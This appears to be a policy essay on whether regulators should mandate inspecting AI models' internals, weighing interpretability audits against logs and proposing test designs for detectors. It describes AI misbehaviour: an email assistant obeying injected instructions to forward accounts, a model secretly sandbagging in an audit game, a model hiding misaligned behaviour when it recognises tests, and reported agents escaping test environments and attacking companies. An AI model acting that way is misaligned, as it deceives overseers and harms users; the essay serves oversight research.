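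The audit hooks work only if someone can reliably trace a decision to a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues usually couldn't do this to their satisfaction, even on short prompts. A law requiring circuit-level logs for every decision would therefore ask for something developers probably can't yet do. Sengupta and colleagues concede that the methods take a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models. They also cite research suggesting that the same behaviour may have several valid explanations. If so, two competent auditors could give different accounts of why the email assistant forwarded the accounts, and a court would have no obvious way to choose between them.

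In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of "scrutability". They begin with the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies. But a readable chain of thought can also make a model open to scrutiny, so someone could accept this argument without wanting a law requiring interpretability.

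UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". Activations could count as "other available evidence", but the definition doesn't name them. The primer also warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that interpretability could eventually replace or even surpass chain-of-thought monitoring, but that the methods "do not yet meet this bar". The Forum is concerned that new architectures might carry out long chains of reasoning in their activations instead of in text. It considers the resulting loss of monitorability a significant drawback, at least until interpretability provides similar insight.

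This argument would support a conditional rule better than a general mandate. A developer that moves its model's reasoning out of the text removes the evidence that auditors now rely on most. A regulator could reasonably ask that developer to show it has an adequate replacement before deploying the model. Developers whose models still reason in readable text would be exempt from this requirement.

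### Evidence that logs cannot give

Logs may also become less useful without any change of architecture. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models to track the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors are now commonly language models that read an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. If those reveal less, activations become more valuable as evidence, but the tools for reading them don't become more accurate.

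The best reason to require access to a model's internals is that they can affect whether a behavioural test is informative. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers subtracted the direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations. An auditor with only the logs would have reported no misaligned behaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers didn't have to interpret a feature's label, because the intervention changed the model's visible behaviour. But the intervention required the ability to edit activations, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

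Another argument for a rule is that inspection is not independent at present. A developer decides which internal methods to use, which transcripts to examine and which findings to publish. Its staff may act honestly and still have a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Developers also compete, so one that delays a release to investigate a strange reading loses time to rivals that never looked. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage, whereas voluntary schemes leave it in place and let a developer narrow its commitments whenever it likes.

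The case for requiring inspection is more mixed when the question is whose instructions an agent followed. The Hugging Face transcripts and the DriftNet results suggest that a complete and accurate log may be enough to answer this after an incident, so internal signals are more useful before the agent acts. This supports monitoring internals during use, while an annual audit could at most check that the monitor works.

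### False assurance, security and cost

Audits normally compare something with a standard, and interpretability has no agreed standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes this point about the risk of losing control of AI in general, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra considers outside assessment valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

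A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust the certificate. In the sandbagging game, the blue team was confident about deploying only one model, and that model was secretly underperforming. If the team had been official auditors, the developer could have shown customers a certificate for it. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model's internals gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny.

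A pass mark would also give developers a reason to make the reading look good. Even without training against the detector, they could submit several versions of a model until one passes. If the test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A rule would need to require developers to report every version they tested.

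A law that names a method may also keep requiring it after researchers lose interest in it. If a legislature had required SAE audits a year before Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority, developers might still be paying for SAEs that few of their own researchers would choose to use.

Inspection also creates security risks, because someone could steal an auditor's copy of the weights. OpenAI's pilot keeps assessors in a secure on-site environment, which reduces this risk but makes them depend on the developer's computers and staff. Activations are sensitive too, because they carry information about the text the model was reading. If an auditor records them from real use of the email assistant, the recordings need the same protection as the employees' emails.

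The resources needed to inspect a model's internals depend almost entirely on the method. Running a linear probe takes very little computing power, while training and labelling SAEs for every layer, or describing every token with a natural language autoencoder, would take a great deal. Reading logs also takes substantial resources, as METR found. A mandate for "mechanistic interpretability" could mean anything from an afternoon's work to a major research project, and a developer under time pressure would be tempted to choose the quickest option.

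Most of these objections apply to a rule that names a method or sets a pass mark, and they are weaker against a duty to preserve models and let auditors run them on site. That duty would also help researchers learn which methods belong in a standard. A legislature could start by requiring access and require particular tests only once independent auditors have reproduced their results.

### What a testable rule would need

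A law that only required developers to inspect their models' internals would be very hard to enforce, because training one probe and reporting its AUROC would arguably comply. A testable rule would have to state what the inspection must determine. For the email assistant, that might be whether, just before a tool call, the agent is about to carry out an instruction from a tool result that its user did not ask it to follow. This wording specifies when to take the reading and requires the detector to predict whether the agent will obey the instruction, rather than just recognise injected text.

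The developer should also fix the layer, the threshold and any dictionary before it sees the test cases. Otherwise it could try hundreds of combinations and report the best one. The auditor would write the cases, or at least keep some of them secret.

Those cases need matched controls. For every inbox with the line about the quarterly accounts, the auditor could make a copy without the line and a similar but harmless version, as Kale and Vishwanath did. A third control would keep the line but have the employee explicitly ask the assistant to do what the email says, with the system prompt permitting it. The stranger's words and the resulting tool call would be the same as in the attack, but the action would be authorised. A detector that responds only to the words would wrongly flag it. The auditor would also include attacks that the agent resists, to check whether the detector can tell them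 from successful ones.

The rule should require a reported error rate, with the number of cases behind it. Suppose the developer claims that its detector misses fewer than a share $p$ of successful attacks, and the detector catches all $n$ of the attacks in the test. The result supports the claim with 95% confidence if

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For a claimed miss rate of 5%, this takes at least 59 successful attacks, and for 1% it takes 299. If the detector misses one attack, the 5% claim needs 93. The same calculation applies to false alarms on the controls. The cases also have to be independent, so 59 rewordings of a single email would count for much less than 59 different attacks. For an agent that rarely obeys injections, collecting even 59 successes could take thousands of attempts.

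These numbers apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker who knows about the detector may write emails that evade it, so the auditor should have time to attack the detector and report the error rate for those attempts separately. The developer would also need to estimate how common attacks are in real use, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on it.

A monitor that reads only the log should be tested on the same cases, since Kale and Vishwanath's text classifier sometimes beat their probe. If the log monitor does as well as the one that reads the model's internals, the developer doesn't need the more intrusive method, and the regulator has no good reason to require it.

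Finally, the auditor should run a causal check whenever the developer claims to know *why* an agent acted. Suppose the developer says that the email assistant forwarded the accounts because a certain direction in its activations marked the stranger's line as the employee's. The auditor could rerun the model from just before the tool call 100 times unchanged, 100 times with that direction removed, and 100 times with a random edit of the same size. If the assistant forwarded the accounts in 60 of the unchanged runs, 20 of the runs with the direction removed, and 58 of the runs with the random edit, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop from 60 to 20, and the random edit would show that not just any disturbance has this effect. The auditor should also read some of the outputs to check that removing the direction hasn't simply broken the model.

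A detector used only as an alarm doesn't need to pass this test. It can be useful because it reliably predicts the bad action, even if removing the signal changes nothing. The rule should therefore require developers to report the result, but not to pass the test. It should also require them to withdraw the explanation if the evidence doesn't support it, and to repeat the tests after each significant update to the model.
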